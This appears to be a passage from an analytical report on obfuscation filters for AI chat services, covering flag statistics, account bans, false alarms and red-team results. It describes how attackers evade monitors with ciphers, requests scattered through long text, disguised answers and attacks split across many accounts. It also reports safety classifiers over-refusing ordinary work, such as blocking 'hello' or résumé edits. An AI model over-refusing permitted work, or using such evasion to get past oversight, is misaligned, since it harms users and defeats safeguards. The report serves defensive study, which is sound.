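Suppose that 0.5% of an ordinary user's messages raise a flag, that 20% of an attacker's do, and that one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker. A flagged message is then 0.20 / 0.005 = 40 times as likely to come from an attacker's account as from an ordinary one. An unflagged message is only 0.80 / 0.995 = 0.804 times as likely. If the flags are independent of one another, the operator can multiply these ratios. For an account with three flags in 20 messages, the result is

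40³ × 0.804¹⁷ ≈ 1,570

The odds that the account belonged to an attacker started at about 1 to 100,000, so they are now about 1,570 to 100,000, a probability of 1.5%. With five flags, the ratio is 40⁵ × 0.804¹⁵, or about 3.9 million, which raises the odds to about 39 to 1, a probability of 97%.

| Flags in 20 messages | Combined ratio | Probability that the account is an attacker's |
|---|---|---|
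| 1 | 0.63 | 0.0006% |
| 2 | 32 | 0.03% |
| 3 | 1,570 | 1.5% |
| 4 | 78,000 | 44% |
| 5 | 3.9 million | 97% |

A single flag in 20 messages makes an account slightly less suspicious than it was at the start, because an attacker would raise four flags on average.

On a service with 10 million accounts, 100 would belong to attackers. After each account had sent 20 messages, about 37 attackers would have at least five flags, as would fewer than one ordinary user on average. No filter that judges messages one at a time could separate the two groups as well. The other 63 attackers would stay below five flags until they sent more messages.

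### When one job explains every flag

The multiplication counts each flag as new evidence. But when a developer works with encoded data all day, the flags all have the same cause, so those after the first few give the operator no new information.

Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to such a developer, and 20% of that developer's messages raise a flag. Then 100,000 accounts include 100 developers and one attacker, all equally likely to have five flags in 20 messages. The probability that an account with five flags belongs to an attacker falls from 97% to about 1%. Waiting for more messages doesn't help, since the probability would still be about 1% after 50 flags in 250 messages. The operator could easily overlook these developers, because they raise the average flag rate among honest users only from 0.5% to 0.52%.

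A filter that checks everything a chat model reads will also flag the same pasted block on every turn, because the model rereads the earlier messages each time it answers. An operator could therefore count 20 flags when the user pasted only one configuration file. Counting distinct blocks avoids that error, but a developer who pastes in a new file every hour will still accumulate flags.

Decoding the stored text before acting on the count does help. If the five blocks turn out to be images from a web page, the developer is cleared. If one of them is a question about making a nerve agent, that message is better evidence than any number of flags. Counting flags is a reasonable way to choose whose text to examine first, but the count is a poor reason to ban anyone.

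### What OpenAI and Anthropic do now

OpenAI already watches accounts this way for dangerous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, though not for encoding itself. According to the Astra system card, an account that crosses a risk threshold in OpenAI's monitoring may go to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a human one. OpenAI looks for patterns such as repeated attempts to chain software exploits. It can then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, invite the user to apply for vetted access, restrict the most capable features, or suspend or ban the account.

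One of the milder measures, a stricter refusal setting, would suit encoded text well. OpenAI trained Astra with an adjustable boundary for refusals, and for accounts that look risky, OpenAI switches to a setting that refuses most requests with both harmless and harmful uses. An account with three unexplained flags could get a similar restriction for encoded text alone, without affecting the user's other requests.

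OpenAI calls account enforcement "a coarse tool" and has expanded its programs for vetted users partly for that reason. Organizations can apply for their teams, and individuals can verify their identity. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a working demonstration of a software flaw under standard access, and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a version for vetted defenders. OpenAI still monitors these users because someone could steal a trusted account. Unlike the flag count, vetting would give a reason to think that an account sending encoded text belongs to one of the 100 developers and not to the attacker.

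The balance between checking accounts and checking single requests has shifted over time. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for users of the earlier GPT-5.3-Codex model, describes a plan to replace account-level checks with request-level ones in most cases. The Astra card describes both kinds of check. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as having applied "our strongest safeguards yet" to its newer models.

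Watching is useful only if the operator acts on what it finds. OpenAI runs a rapid-response program that investigates newly discovered jailbreaks, and it tests new models against earlier jailbreaks. An operator could handle ciphers the same way. After working out a cipher, it can add a decoder and run it over all the flagged text it has stored. Slow responses can have serious consequences. According to CNAS, researchers reported a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 within days of its release in June, and Anthropic did not immediately fix it and disable access. The US government then barred all foreign nationals from the model, and Anthropic took it offline for everyone, although the severity of the jailbreak was still in dispute.

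When Anthropic released Fable 5, it required business customers to let it keep their conversations for 30 days, its most visible step toward watching accounts. PhyseaWiki, an online guide to AI, quotes Anthropic as saying it may keep a session for up to two years if it flags the session for a policy violation, even for customers whose data it doesn't normally store. An obfuscation flag isn't a finding that anyone broke a rule, so an operator would have to decide which period applies to text it can't read.

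### The Codex bans of autumn 2026

In October and November 2026, a number of people reported warnings or bans for "cyber abuse" after using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for reverse engineering. Reverse engineering means working out how a finished program or device operates without its source code. Koebler (2026) reported the cases for 404 Media in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*. A tool of the same name lets an AI agent extract and read the software inside a device. Many people had used it to remove advertising from their televisions or to revive gadgets whose makers had abandoned them.

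*Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering*, from the website VPNLab, gives dates for three user reports. On October 12, a user reported losing a four-year-old account after trying the tool with Codex. On October 23, a user called log4j, who had worked on Samsung televisions, reported a ban that cost about $500 and denied ever looking for vulnerabilities. On November 2, a developer reported being warned after a security review of their own code. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code reported refusals but no bans.

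Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, replied on X on October 26 that the blocks were "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries". Gogineni added that OpenAI doesn't prohibit reverse engineering with Codex and was fixing the problem. The company itself has not said how many accounts the blocks affected or whether it will restore them.

These reports come from the users themselves, and some may have left things out, but Gogineni's reply makes it likely that many of the autumn cases were mistakes. Similar complaints predate the tool. In *Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes losing an account on June 21 after testing the security of their own app, and then losing the appeal.

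None of the reports shows that encoded text caused a ban, so the cases are only indirect evidence about obfuscation flags. But they closely match the developer in the example. Compiled programs are mostly unreadable data, and someone who spends weeks reverse-engineering one will trigger the same flag repeatedly for the same innocent reason.

A ban also does far more harm than a refusal. The user may lose a paid subscription and a tool their job depends on, so an operator needs to be much surer before banning an account than before refusing a message. Even if every assumption in the first calculation held, about one in 40 accounts with exactly five flags would be innocent.

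Silent monitoring makes such mistakes harder to avoid. Users can change a request that is refused, but they don't learn about accumulating flags until their account stops working. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, another forum post, a developer who had been building an ordinary export tool asks how to use Codex without triggering enforcement. A warning, for example after the third flag, would give honest users a chance to explain. Attackers would also learn from the warning that they are being watched, but they would learn that from a ban anyway.

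Strict enforcement can also leave the operator with less to watch. Koebler found people moving to models they can run on their own computers, where no provider sees what they do.

### Answers that cannot be taken back

Monitoring allows action only after the user has the answer, but for spam this is often tolerable. If a spammer needs 10,000 messages and 20% of them are flagged, the account will reach five flags after about 25 messages. Banning it promptly prevents more than 99% of the campaign.

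Someone building a weapon may need far fewer answers. By the fifth flag, that person has received five answers that nobody checked, enough for a tenth of the 50-step project in the earlier example. If one of those answers supplied the only step the person couldn't manage alone, the ban comes too late. For some high-risk uses, OpenAI intervenes during the answer instead of leaving the case to account reviews. It pauses the answer when a probe suggests harmful content, and resumes only if a second check finds the content harmless. If the answer is in cipher, the second check must be able to read it.

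An operator can sometimes limit the damage afterwards. OpenAI caught the developer of the ScopeCreep malware through its large-scale monitoring for cyber abuse, although the developer had taken steps to avoid detection. It banned all the associated ChatGPT accounts and worked with a code-hosting company to take down the malicious files. The malware was disguised, but nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that the conversations were. A takedown also can't remove instructions that a user has copied into a notebook.

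### Attackers with many accounts

The calculation also assumes that each attacker has one account. Someone with 50 encoded questions could spread them across 17 accounts, asking no more than three from each. If each account sent 20 messages, none would look more than 1.5% likely to belong to an attacker. Mixing in enough ordinary messages would have a similar effect.

OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who combine harmless-looking steps across sessions and accounts. The AI Brief's *Our commitment to community safety*, a summary of an OpenAI post, adds that the company may ban a user's other accounts and try to stop new ones from opening. Stored text could help connect these accounts. If the same unusual cipher appears in 17 new accounts within a week, the operator has good reason to review them together. It should still decode a sample first, because a popular puzzle or a new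 programming tool would produce the same pattern.

The opposite problem arises when many people share an account. A company that builds an app on a provider's model may send thousands of customers' messages through its own account. If 1,000 customers each send 20 messages a day, a flag rate of 0.5% produces 100 flags a day even if none of them is an attacker. OpenAI can see only the account's total unless the company attaches an optional identifier for each end user, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole app.

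### Storing text that nobody has read

An operator can decode text later only if someone has stored it, and many business customers pay for zero data retention, under which the provider deletes their prompts and answers after processing them. Hospitals and banks, for example, may need this to meet their legal duties. The text most likely to be flagged as obfuscated also includes passwords and access keys, which are among the worst things to leave in a log.

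Anthropic's 30-day rule for Fable 5 ran into this conflict. In August, Anthropic softened the rule and announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a program in which companies with zero-retention policies keep the data on their own servers or with certain cloud providers. Until the program was ready, eligible companies could use Fable without Anthropic retaining any data.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar approach. The company's existing checks for zero-retention customers judged each exchange separately, so they couldn't detect a pattern. The new system, Private Safety Processing, stores the text either on servers the customer controls or on OpenAI's servers with encryption keys the customer holds. Automated checks examine related exchanges together and send OpenAI only the type and severity of a suspected problem. Customers can see the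 full alert and may share the text if they want to appeal. In its developer guide, OpenAI still reserves the right to make some models ineligible for zero retention.

This could work well for text that software can decode, because the decoders can run where the data is. It would work less well for an unknown cipher, because an alert could show only that an account keeps sending unreadable text, and nobody at OpenAI could examine the text to find out why. The customer could examine it, and would often recognize its own file format immediately. But if the customer is the attacker or doesn't reply, OpenAI would have to decide about the account from the flags alone.

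## How often flagged text is harmful, and what false alarms cost

When harmful messages are very rare, as they almost certainly are on a large chat service, a detector can classify almost every message correctly even though almost all the messages it flags are harmless. The published accuracy of an obfuscation filter is therefore little help in deciding how an operator should respond to a flag.

### From base rate to precision

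Three numbers determine the precision of a flag. The base rate, b, is here the share of all exchanges that are both harmful and disguised. The detection rate, D, is the share of those that the detector flags. The false positive rate, F, is the share of all other exchanges that it flags. (Harmful requests in plain text are left to the ordinary content filter, so they count as harmless here.) Out of N exchanges, the detector flags N × b × D harmful ones and N × (1 − b) × F harmless ones. Dividing the first number by the total gives the precision, and N cancels out:

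precision = bD / (bD + (1 − b)F)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence.

Suppose a service handles 100 million exchanges, of which 1,000 are harmful and disguised. That base rate of one in 100,000 is an assumption, since providers don't seem to have published a real figure. A detector that catches 90% of the harmful exchanges flags 900 of them. Suppose its false positive rate is 0.4%, which is roughly what the characters-per-token filter appears to have achieved on English test prompts with Llama 3.2's tokenizer. The detector then also flags about 400,000 harmless exchanges, so only about 0.2% of the exchanges it flags are harmful (900 of 400,900). At a false positive rate of 0.05%, it flags about 50,000 harmless exchanges, and about 1.8% of the exchanges it flags are harmful.

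The result depends heavily on the assumed base rate.

| Harmful and disguised, per 100 million | Precision at 0.4% false positives | Precision at 0.05% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.002% | 0.02% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 18% | 64% |

Catching more attacks hardly improves precision. Catching all 1,000 harmful exchanges would raise it only from 0.22% to 0.25%, while halving the false positive rate would nearly double it.

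False alarms make up a smaller share of flags in laboratory tests than in ordinary use, because much more of the test text is encoded. Zychlinski and Kainan tested their filter on 101,844 encoded prompts and 19,816 plain ones. If it caught every encoded prompt and wrongly flagged 0.4% of the plain ones, it raised only about 80 false alarms, and 99.9% of its flags were correct. But the test counted a flag as correct if the text was encoded, whether or not it was harmful. Most of the prompts were harmless questions about subjects such as a video game, so most of the correct flags were on harmless text.

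### How much ordinary text is encoded

Even a perfect detector of encoding would flag harmless encoded text. If one harmless exchange in 200 contained a base64 image, an access key or a similar string, the detector would flag 500,000 of them along with the 1,000 attacks, and its precision would again be about 0.2%. To distinguish the attacks from the harmless exchanges, the operator would have to find out what the text contains or use other information about the exchange.

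The prevalence of encoded text in ordinary use therefore limits precision, but nobody seems to have measured it. *WildChat* (2024), a public collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT, includes counts of languages, conversation lengths and toxic messages, but apparently not of encoded text. No such count has turned up for other public chat logs either.

Toxicity figures can't replace the missing base rate of harm in flagged text. In WildChat, one automatic detector marked 8.1% of user messages as toxic and another marked 6.1%, but both marked only 3.7%. Even for readable text, then, the measured rate depends on the detector. Toxicity also includes content such as insults, which people rarely encode.

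A researcher could measure how common encoded text is fairly easily by running an obfuscation filter over WildChat, decoding what software can decode and checking a sample of the rest by hand. About 47% of the messages are in languages other than English, so the filter would first need to handle those languages. The result would apply only to people typing to a chatbot, but coding agents read whole repositories, which probably contain much more encoded text.

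The base rate of harmful encoded text is harder to measure. If it is one in 100,000, a random sample of 5,000 exchanges would probably contain none. An operator could learn more by reviewing only flagged exchanges. At a precision of 0.2%, a sample of 1,000 flagged exchanges would contain about two harmful ones on average, and would have about a 14% chance of containing none. Reviewers can count only the messages they decode, so the estimate would omit the best-disguised attacks.

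### When refusal is worth the false alarms

Under the earlier rule, refusal is justified only if precision (the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful) times the harm prevented exceeds the harmless share times the harm done by a wrongful refusal. In the example, the detector flags about 444 harmless exchanges for each harmful one, so preventing one harm must outweigh about 444 wrongful refusals, or about 56 at the lower false positive rate.

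Help with a nerve agent easily passes that test, but help with a spam message probably doesn't. The operator can't read the text, so it has to average the harm over everything attackers might hide. Suppose 999 of the 1,000 harmful messages ask for spam, each as bad as 10 wrongful refusals, and one asks for weapons help as bad as 10 million. The average is about 10,000, far above 444, but nearly all of it comes from the weapons request. The case for refusing unreadable text therefore depends on how likely such extreme requests are, which is even harder to measure than the base rate.

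The rule counts only the harm that refusal prevents, which may be much less than the harm an answer would contribute to. If half the attackers could get the same help elsewhere, one harm would have to outweigh about 889 wrongful refusals, instead of 444, for refusal to be justified.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a case in which a refusal would have prevented little. Researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. This led to the US government's order in June. When Anthropic tested other models, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, all of them could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless coding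 and debugging.

Anthropic also accepts false alarms for a reason that the rule leaves out. It deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones. Many jailbreaks get only slightly past the classifier's boundary, so with a wide margin the attacker gets an answer only to a borderline question. This argument is weaker for encoded text, because a cipher that gets past an obfuscation filter can carry any request, not just a borderline one.

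### The same calculation for all five responses

The other responses change both sides of the rule. They usually prevent less harm than refusal but cost honest users less. To compare them, take the 900 harmful and 400,000 harmless exchanges that the detector flags in the example and count a wrongful refusal as 1 unit. The following assumptions are invented:

- Watching the account prevents a fifth of the harm. One flagged honest user in 100,000 loses an account by mistake, which is as bad as 1,000 refusals, so the average cost is 0.01.
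- A stronger reviewer can read and block half the harmful messages, and the rest get an answer. The reviewer wrongly refuses 1% of honest users, and the delay costs as much again, for a total of 0.02.
- A weaker model can do a tenth as much harm, and its poorer answer costs an honest user 0.2.
- When the operator asks for plain text, one attacker in ten complies, and half of those get past the content filter. Four honest users in five resend the text at a cost of 0.1, while the fifth gives up, which is as bad as a refusal. The average is 0.28.

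The last three columns show the total cost, including the harm that still occurs, for three values of the harm from answering one harmful exchange.

| Response | Harm that still occurs | Cost per honest user | Harm of 100 | Harm of 1,000 | Harm of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and do nothing | 100% | 0 | 90,000 | 900,000 | 9,000,000 |
| Watch the account | 80% | 0.01 | 76,000 | 724,000 | 7,204,000 |
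| Escalation | 50% | 0.02 | 53,000 | 458,000 | 4,508,000 |
| Fallback | 10% | 0.2 | 89,000 | 170,000 | 980,000 |
| Ask for plain text | 5% | 0.28 | 116,500 | 157,000 | 562,000 |
| Refusal | 0% | 1 | 400,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |

Escalation has the lowest loss when a harmful answer is as bad as 100 refusals, asking for plain text when it is as bad as 1,000, and refusal when it is as bad as 10,000. The loss from refusal is the same in every column because refusal prevents all the harm from flagged text, leaving only the loss to honest users.

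Stricter responses make more sense when the detector raises fewer false alarms. With 50,000 false alarms instead of 400,000, refusal leads to a loss of 50,000 units. That makes it the response with the lowest loss in the middle column too, where asking for plain text leads to a loss of 59,000. In the column for a harm of 100, asking for plain text becomes better than escalation. An operator that sharply reduces its false alarms might therefore reasonably treat the text it still flags more strictly.

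The ranking depends on the invented numbers. If the weaker model could do only a hundredth as much harm, fallback's losses would be 89,000 and 170,000 in the last two columns, and it would be the best response in both. The table also omits the cost of running the reviewer and presents the responses as alternatives, although an operator can escalate first and then choose another response for whatever the reviewer can't read.

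### Why published flag rates are hard to compare

An operator can't assume that another company's false positive rate applies to its own system, because the published figures measure different things. Most come from systems that detect dangerous subjects, and encoded text is only part of what those systems block.

| Figure | Share of what | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 percentage points | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | Refused them in addition to Claude's own refusals |
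| 0.073% | Queries in real traffic | Refused them, using a later version of the same design |
| 0.05% | Queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Marked them for refusal in a trial that blocked nothing |
| 5.5% | The same traffic | Sent them to a second check |
| Under 5% | Claude Fable 5 sessions | Switched to a weaker model at least once |
| 0.03% | Claude Fable 5 traffic, estimated | Limited help with AI development |
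| About 0.4% | Harmless English test prompts | Flagged them as encoded |

The rate of flags per session can be much higher than the rate per query, because a long session gives the classifier many chances to trigger. If the classifier flags each query independently with probability q, the chance of at least one flag in n queries is 1 − (1 − q)^n. At 2.52 queries per session, the average in *WildChat*, a 5% rate per session corresponds to 2% of queries. In a coding session of 50 queries, it corresponds to only 0.1%. Flags aren't independent in practice, since a conversation about viruses may trigger the classifier repeatedly, so the true rate per query could be higher.

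Fable's figure therefore doesn't show that its classifiers were 100 times as prone to false alarms as the system with the 0.05% rate. They were broader, covering most of biology and cybersecurity, but it's unclear how much of the gap comes from that. None of the figures for real traffic is strictly a false positive rate either, because some of the blocked requests must have been harmful. The difference is tiny if harmful requests are as rare as in the example.

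Anthropic's 2025 system appears in the table twice, at 0.38 points and 0.073%. Sharma and colleagues measured the first with rules about chemical weapons only, and Cunningham and colleagues measured the second on a rebuilt version whose rules also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Broader rules produced more refusals in the 2025 work, where classifiers built by the same method refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic when the rules covered all four kinds of weapon.

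The figure is lower partly because developers choose how strict a classifier is. Sharma and colleagues accepted thresholds that raised refusals on multi-turn WildChat conversations by up to half a percentage point. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. A refusal rate therefore reflects both how good the classifier is and how many false alarms the developer was willing to tolerate, and it means little without the share of attacks caught at the same threshold.

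Two classifiers with the same refusal rate on a benchmark can have different rates on real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set both the rebuilt system and their newer exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. On real traffic, the first refused 0.073% and the second 0.038%. An operator can use a public chat log to choose a starting threshold, but it has to measure the false positive rate on its own users.

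### Censors looking for disguised traffic

Internet censors face a closely related problem. Tor, a network that relays users' internet traffic through volunteers' computers, helps people reach blocked websites. Censors try to block Tor too, so its users can disguise their connections with obfs4, a tool that makes the data look like random bytes. A censor can look for suspiciously random connections, much as an obfuscation filter looks for text that is unlike ordinary writing. The same arithmetic applies, although here the researchers want to protect the people disguising their traffic.

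In *On Precisely Detecting Censorship Circumvention in Real-World Networks*, Wails, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) tested a leading detection method on about 13 million ordinary connections from a university's wireless network. The detector caught 98% of disguised connections and wrongly flagged 3% of ordinary ones. With equal numbers of each, as in earlier tests, its precision (the share of flagged connections that were disguised) was 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.03), or 97%. With the same detection and false alarm rates but 1,000 ordinary connections for every disguised one, its precision was 0.98 / (0.98 + 30), or 3%.

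The false positive rate was also higher on real traffic. Earlier researchers had reported 0.3% for a version of the detector that measured only randomness, using ordinary web connections as the harmless examples. Wails and colleagues got 6% for the same method, perhaps because the campus traffic was much more varied. The rate was 19% for connections to rarely used network ports (numbers that usually indicate which service a connection is for). The 0.4% in the example may also be too low for real use, because it comes from a narrow set of English prompts. Configuration files, data tables and messages in other languages could easily raise it several times over, and the users who send them would receive most of the false alarms.

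A neural network reduced the false positive rate to 0.29%, but when ordinary connections outnumbered those used to get around censorship by 1,000 to one, that still meant about three false alarms for every real detection. To reduce false alarms, Wails and colleagues combined evidence from several connections to the same server. After at most 38 connections, the method identified every server that people were using to get around censorship and flagged no others.

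This supports watching accounts rather than judging single messages, but many flags on one account are weaker evidence than many flags on one server, because developers who work with encoded data trigger a filter consistently. A server set up for Tor receives disguised connections all the time, while most ordinary servers evidently didn't trigger the detector consistently.

The method also needed little storage, at most 14 bits for each server and port. An AI provider could likewise keep a count of flags per account without storing anyone's text. That would keep customers' passwords out of its logs, but the provider would have nothing to decode when an account looked suspicious.

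### Harmless programs that look like malware

Antivirus software has a similar difficulty with packed programs. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and adds a small routine that restores the program when it runs. Malware authors use packers to hide from scanners, while software companies use them to protect their code from copying.

*When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) examined three years of files from a security company's customers. At least 75% of the malicious programs were packed, and up to 50% of the harmless ones were too. By Bayes' rule, learning that a program is packed multiplies the odds that it is malicious by 0.75 / 0.50, or 1.5. If one program in 100 is malicious, about one in 67 packed programs is. An earlier study cited in the paper, covering three million downloads, found known packers on 58% of malicious files and 54% of harmless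 ones, which makes packing almost useless as evidence that a file is malicious.

Many antivirus products treated packing as strong evidence that a program was malicious. Aghakhani and colleagues took 613 programs from a fresh copy of Windows 10, packed them with a commercial packer and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that runs files through dozens of scanners. In 564 cases, more than ten scanners labeled the program malicious. Six of the products used machine learning without running the program, and the researchers concluded that all six had learned to classify packed programs as malicious.

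The researchers reproduced the mistake by training a classifier on packed malware and unpacked harmless programs. It then flagged many packed harmless programs. Adding packed harmless programs to the training data reduced the errors, because most packers leave traces of the original file that a classifier can use. But the improvement didn't carry over reliably to new packers. When the researchers left one packer at a time out of the training data, the classifier wrongly flagged between 44% and 83% of harmless programs for three of the packers. It couldn't distinguish harmful programs from harmless ones at all when the whole program was strongly encrypted.

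A classifier trained on encoded prompts could overestimate how often encoded text is harmful, because published collections of jailbreaks contain plenty of harmful encoded text and ordinary chat data may contain little harmless encoded text. Adding harmless base64 to the training data should help with base64 but may do nothing for an unfamiliar cipher.

Labeling can also reinforce the error. Researchers often decide which programs count as malware by checking how many scanners flag them, so a harmless packed program can enter the next training set as malware. An operator that recorded every refused cipher as an attack would make the same mistake, and its precision would look excellent because it was counting its own flags as proof of harm.

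The comparison with malware has limits. An analyst can run a packed program in isolation and see what it does, which is often easier than breaking a cipher. Malware is also probably much more common among suspicious files than harmful ciphers are among chat messages, so weak evidence is even less useful to the chat operator.

### Complaints about Claude Fable 5

The harm from a wrongful refusal depends on who receives it and how often. The best recent examples come from the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, although its classifiers screened for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and none of the complaints below concerned encoded text. Users were also harmed less than if every flagged request had simply been refused, because an older model usually took over.

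One complaint began as a bug report on GitHub by Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling. Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, dates it to June 9, the day of the launch. Famulare reported that the classifier had blocked a message consisting only of "hello!" in six sessions in a row. The model hadn't read any files or used any tools, according to the report as quoted in *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. He concluded that the classifier was reacting to the fixed text that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, sends with every request, such as its instructions and tool descriptions.

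The same could happen with an obfuscation filter. If an app's standing instructions contain one base64 image, the filter may flag every request from that app, whatever its users type. The false positive rate across the whole service would hardly change.

Other reports came from people who work close to restricted subjects. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, wrote on X that the classifier treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. One GitHub user couldn't get help editing a résumé for a job in application security. Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, said that Fable "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026, *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable*). Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, praised the model on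 X but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Goldman.

These complaints are compatible with Anthropic's statement that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. People who never met a false alarm had no reason to report anything, so the complaints are poor evidence of the overall rate. The average also gives little indication of how false alarms were distributed among users. Suppose 0.4% of messages are falsely flagged and every user sends 100 messages a month. If the false alarms are spread evenly, each user gets about one every two and a half months. If they all fall on 1% of users, each of those users has 40 messages a month flagged and can barely use the service.

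*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside test, tried to measure the rate of false alarms instead of relying on anecdotes. It gave harmless academic questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam for language models, to Fable 5 and, for comparison, to Opus 4.8. The number of harmless questions is known, so a rate can be calculated, but exam questions aren't typical requests. The study also warns that Anthropic can change the classifier at any time without changing the model.

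Anthropic's new cybersecurity classifier at the end of June increased false alarms in ordinary coding, while its August update removed most of the biology fallbacks. Anthropic said that users should see far fewer fallbacks when they ask about symptoms or want a lab result explained. It said it had accepted many false positives from the original broad filter because misuse in biology could be catastrophic, an argument much like the cost rule.

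Anthropic now considers false positive rates when deciding whether to charge for blocked requests. According to its help page, users pay for some requests that a classifier blocks before the model has written anything, a policy meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. This applies to biology, distillation and frontier language model development, where the company says its false positive rates were lowest as of September. Users don't pay for these blocks in cybersecurity. Anthropic's developer guide says the list may change as the company continues to measure its errors. By the same reasoning, an operator shouldn't charge for refusing encoded text until it knows how often those refusals are mistaken.

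Security engineers still have reason to complain. The help page tells users to expect "high fallback rates" for cybersecurity work. In November, for example, a product engineer described in a blog post, ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), how they had asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product they were responsible for. It found a simple flaw with a one-line fix, but the safeguards stopped the work.

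Anthropic lets security professionals apply for an exemption, but the engineer objected to waiting several business days, handing over an identity document and giving up any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval. They instead used GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, on a European hosting service. The model confirmed the flaw, helped fix it and checked the fix. The post argues that criminals can use such models too, so the safeguards mainly delay defenders.

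This is one person's account, and it doesn't show that the open model could match Fable on a difficult attack. But it does describe a harm that is easy to overlook when applying the simple rule. If a refusal leaves a security flaw open for another week, the people at risk include the product's customers, who never messaged the model. And when an engineer switches to another model after a false alarm, the operator sees only one blocked request and an inactive user account in its own records.

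## Whether attackers switch to disguises that are not flagged

The calculations so far assume that a detector keeps catching the same share of attacks. But attackers can change their methods once they notice the detector, while honest users mostly keep sending what they always sent. Suppose most attackers in the example of 100 million exchanges switch to other disguises, so the detector catches 100 harmful exchanges instead of 900 but still flags about 400,000 harmless ones. Refusing flagged exchanges is then worthwhile only if preventing one harm outweighs 4,000 wrongful refusals, up from 444.

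The detector prevented harm without flagging anyone if some of the attackers behind the missing 800 exchanges gave up or had to use a disguise that garbled the model's answers. An operator who looked only at the flags might conclude that encoded attacks had stopped, turn the detector off and see them return. The detector's value therefore depends on how much the switch hinders attackers and whether another safeguard catches what they switch to.

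A detector that looks for unreadable text pushes attackers toward disguises that read as ordinary language, such as code words, metaphors and requests split into harmless-looking pieces. These disguises use mostly familiar words, so they hardly change the number of characters per token.

### The shift to readable disguises

Most of what defenders have published about this shift comes from tests of Anthropic's classifiers. Those classifiers check for both ciphers and help with weapons, so the results apply only indirectly to a simple obfuscation filter.

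Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 2025) describes tests by two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Their testers attacked several versions of Anthropic's classifiers, some before release and some after, and got harmful requests past them with ciphers and character substitutions. They also found universal jailbreaks tailored to Anthropic's defenses, which split harmful text into fragments that looked harmless in a longer passage. Anthropic patched some weaknesses individually, but one universal jailbreak, which encoded harmful conversations in a way the classifiers missed, led the company to "fundamentally restructure" its safeguards.

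In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described two kinds of attack that had worked against the 2025 system. In one, the attacker scattered pieces of a request through a long text and had the model put them together. In the other, the model disguised its answer. Some answers were in encodings such as base64, which a classifier can recognize from the answer alone. Others used innocent names, metaphors or riddles and read as ordinary English. Anthropic responded with the exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the prompt that set up the disguise.

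The order of events fits the prediction. Anthropic trained its classifiers to block ciphers, and testers then succeeded with disguises that didn't look like ciphers. But testers also kept using ciphers. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 28 jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, and 19 of them used ciphers. Most of the 28 came from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards. The researchers chose the collection for variety, so it doesn't show how common each method is, but it suggests that encoding text was still a normal method for attackers.

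These testers were also unusually motivated. Anthropic paid some of them to find universal jailbreaks, and the government teams had documents and access that ordinary attackers lack. Someone who wants help with a spam campaign may try base64 once and give up. The tests show that skilled people can switch disguises, but no provider appears to have published how many real attackers do so after a refusal.

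### Red-team results for Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic measured whether its new design made jailbreaks harder to find. Participants in its testing program tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. Cunningham and colleagues counted a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as the answer from an unguarded model.

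| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per thousand attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Production system, which starts with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

Four of the 13 attacks on the oldest system got answers to all eight questions, and testers needed an average of 27 hours to find each one. Only one attack did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find. Testers found no such attack in about 1,700 hours of work on the production system.

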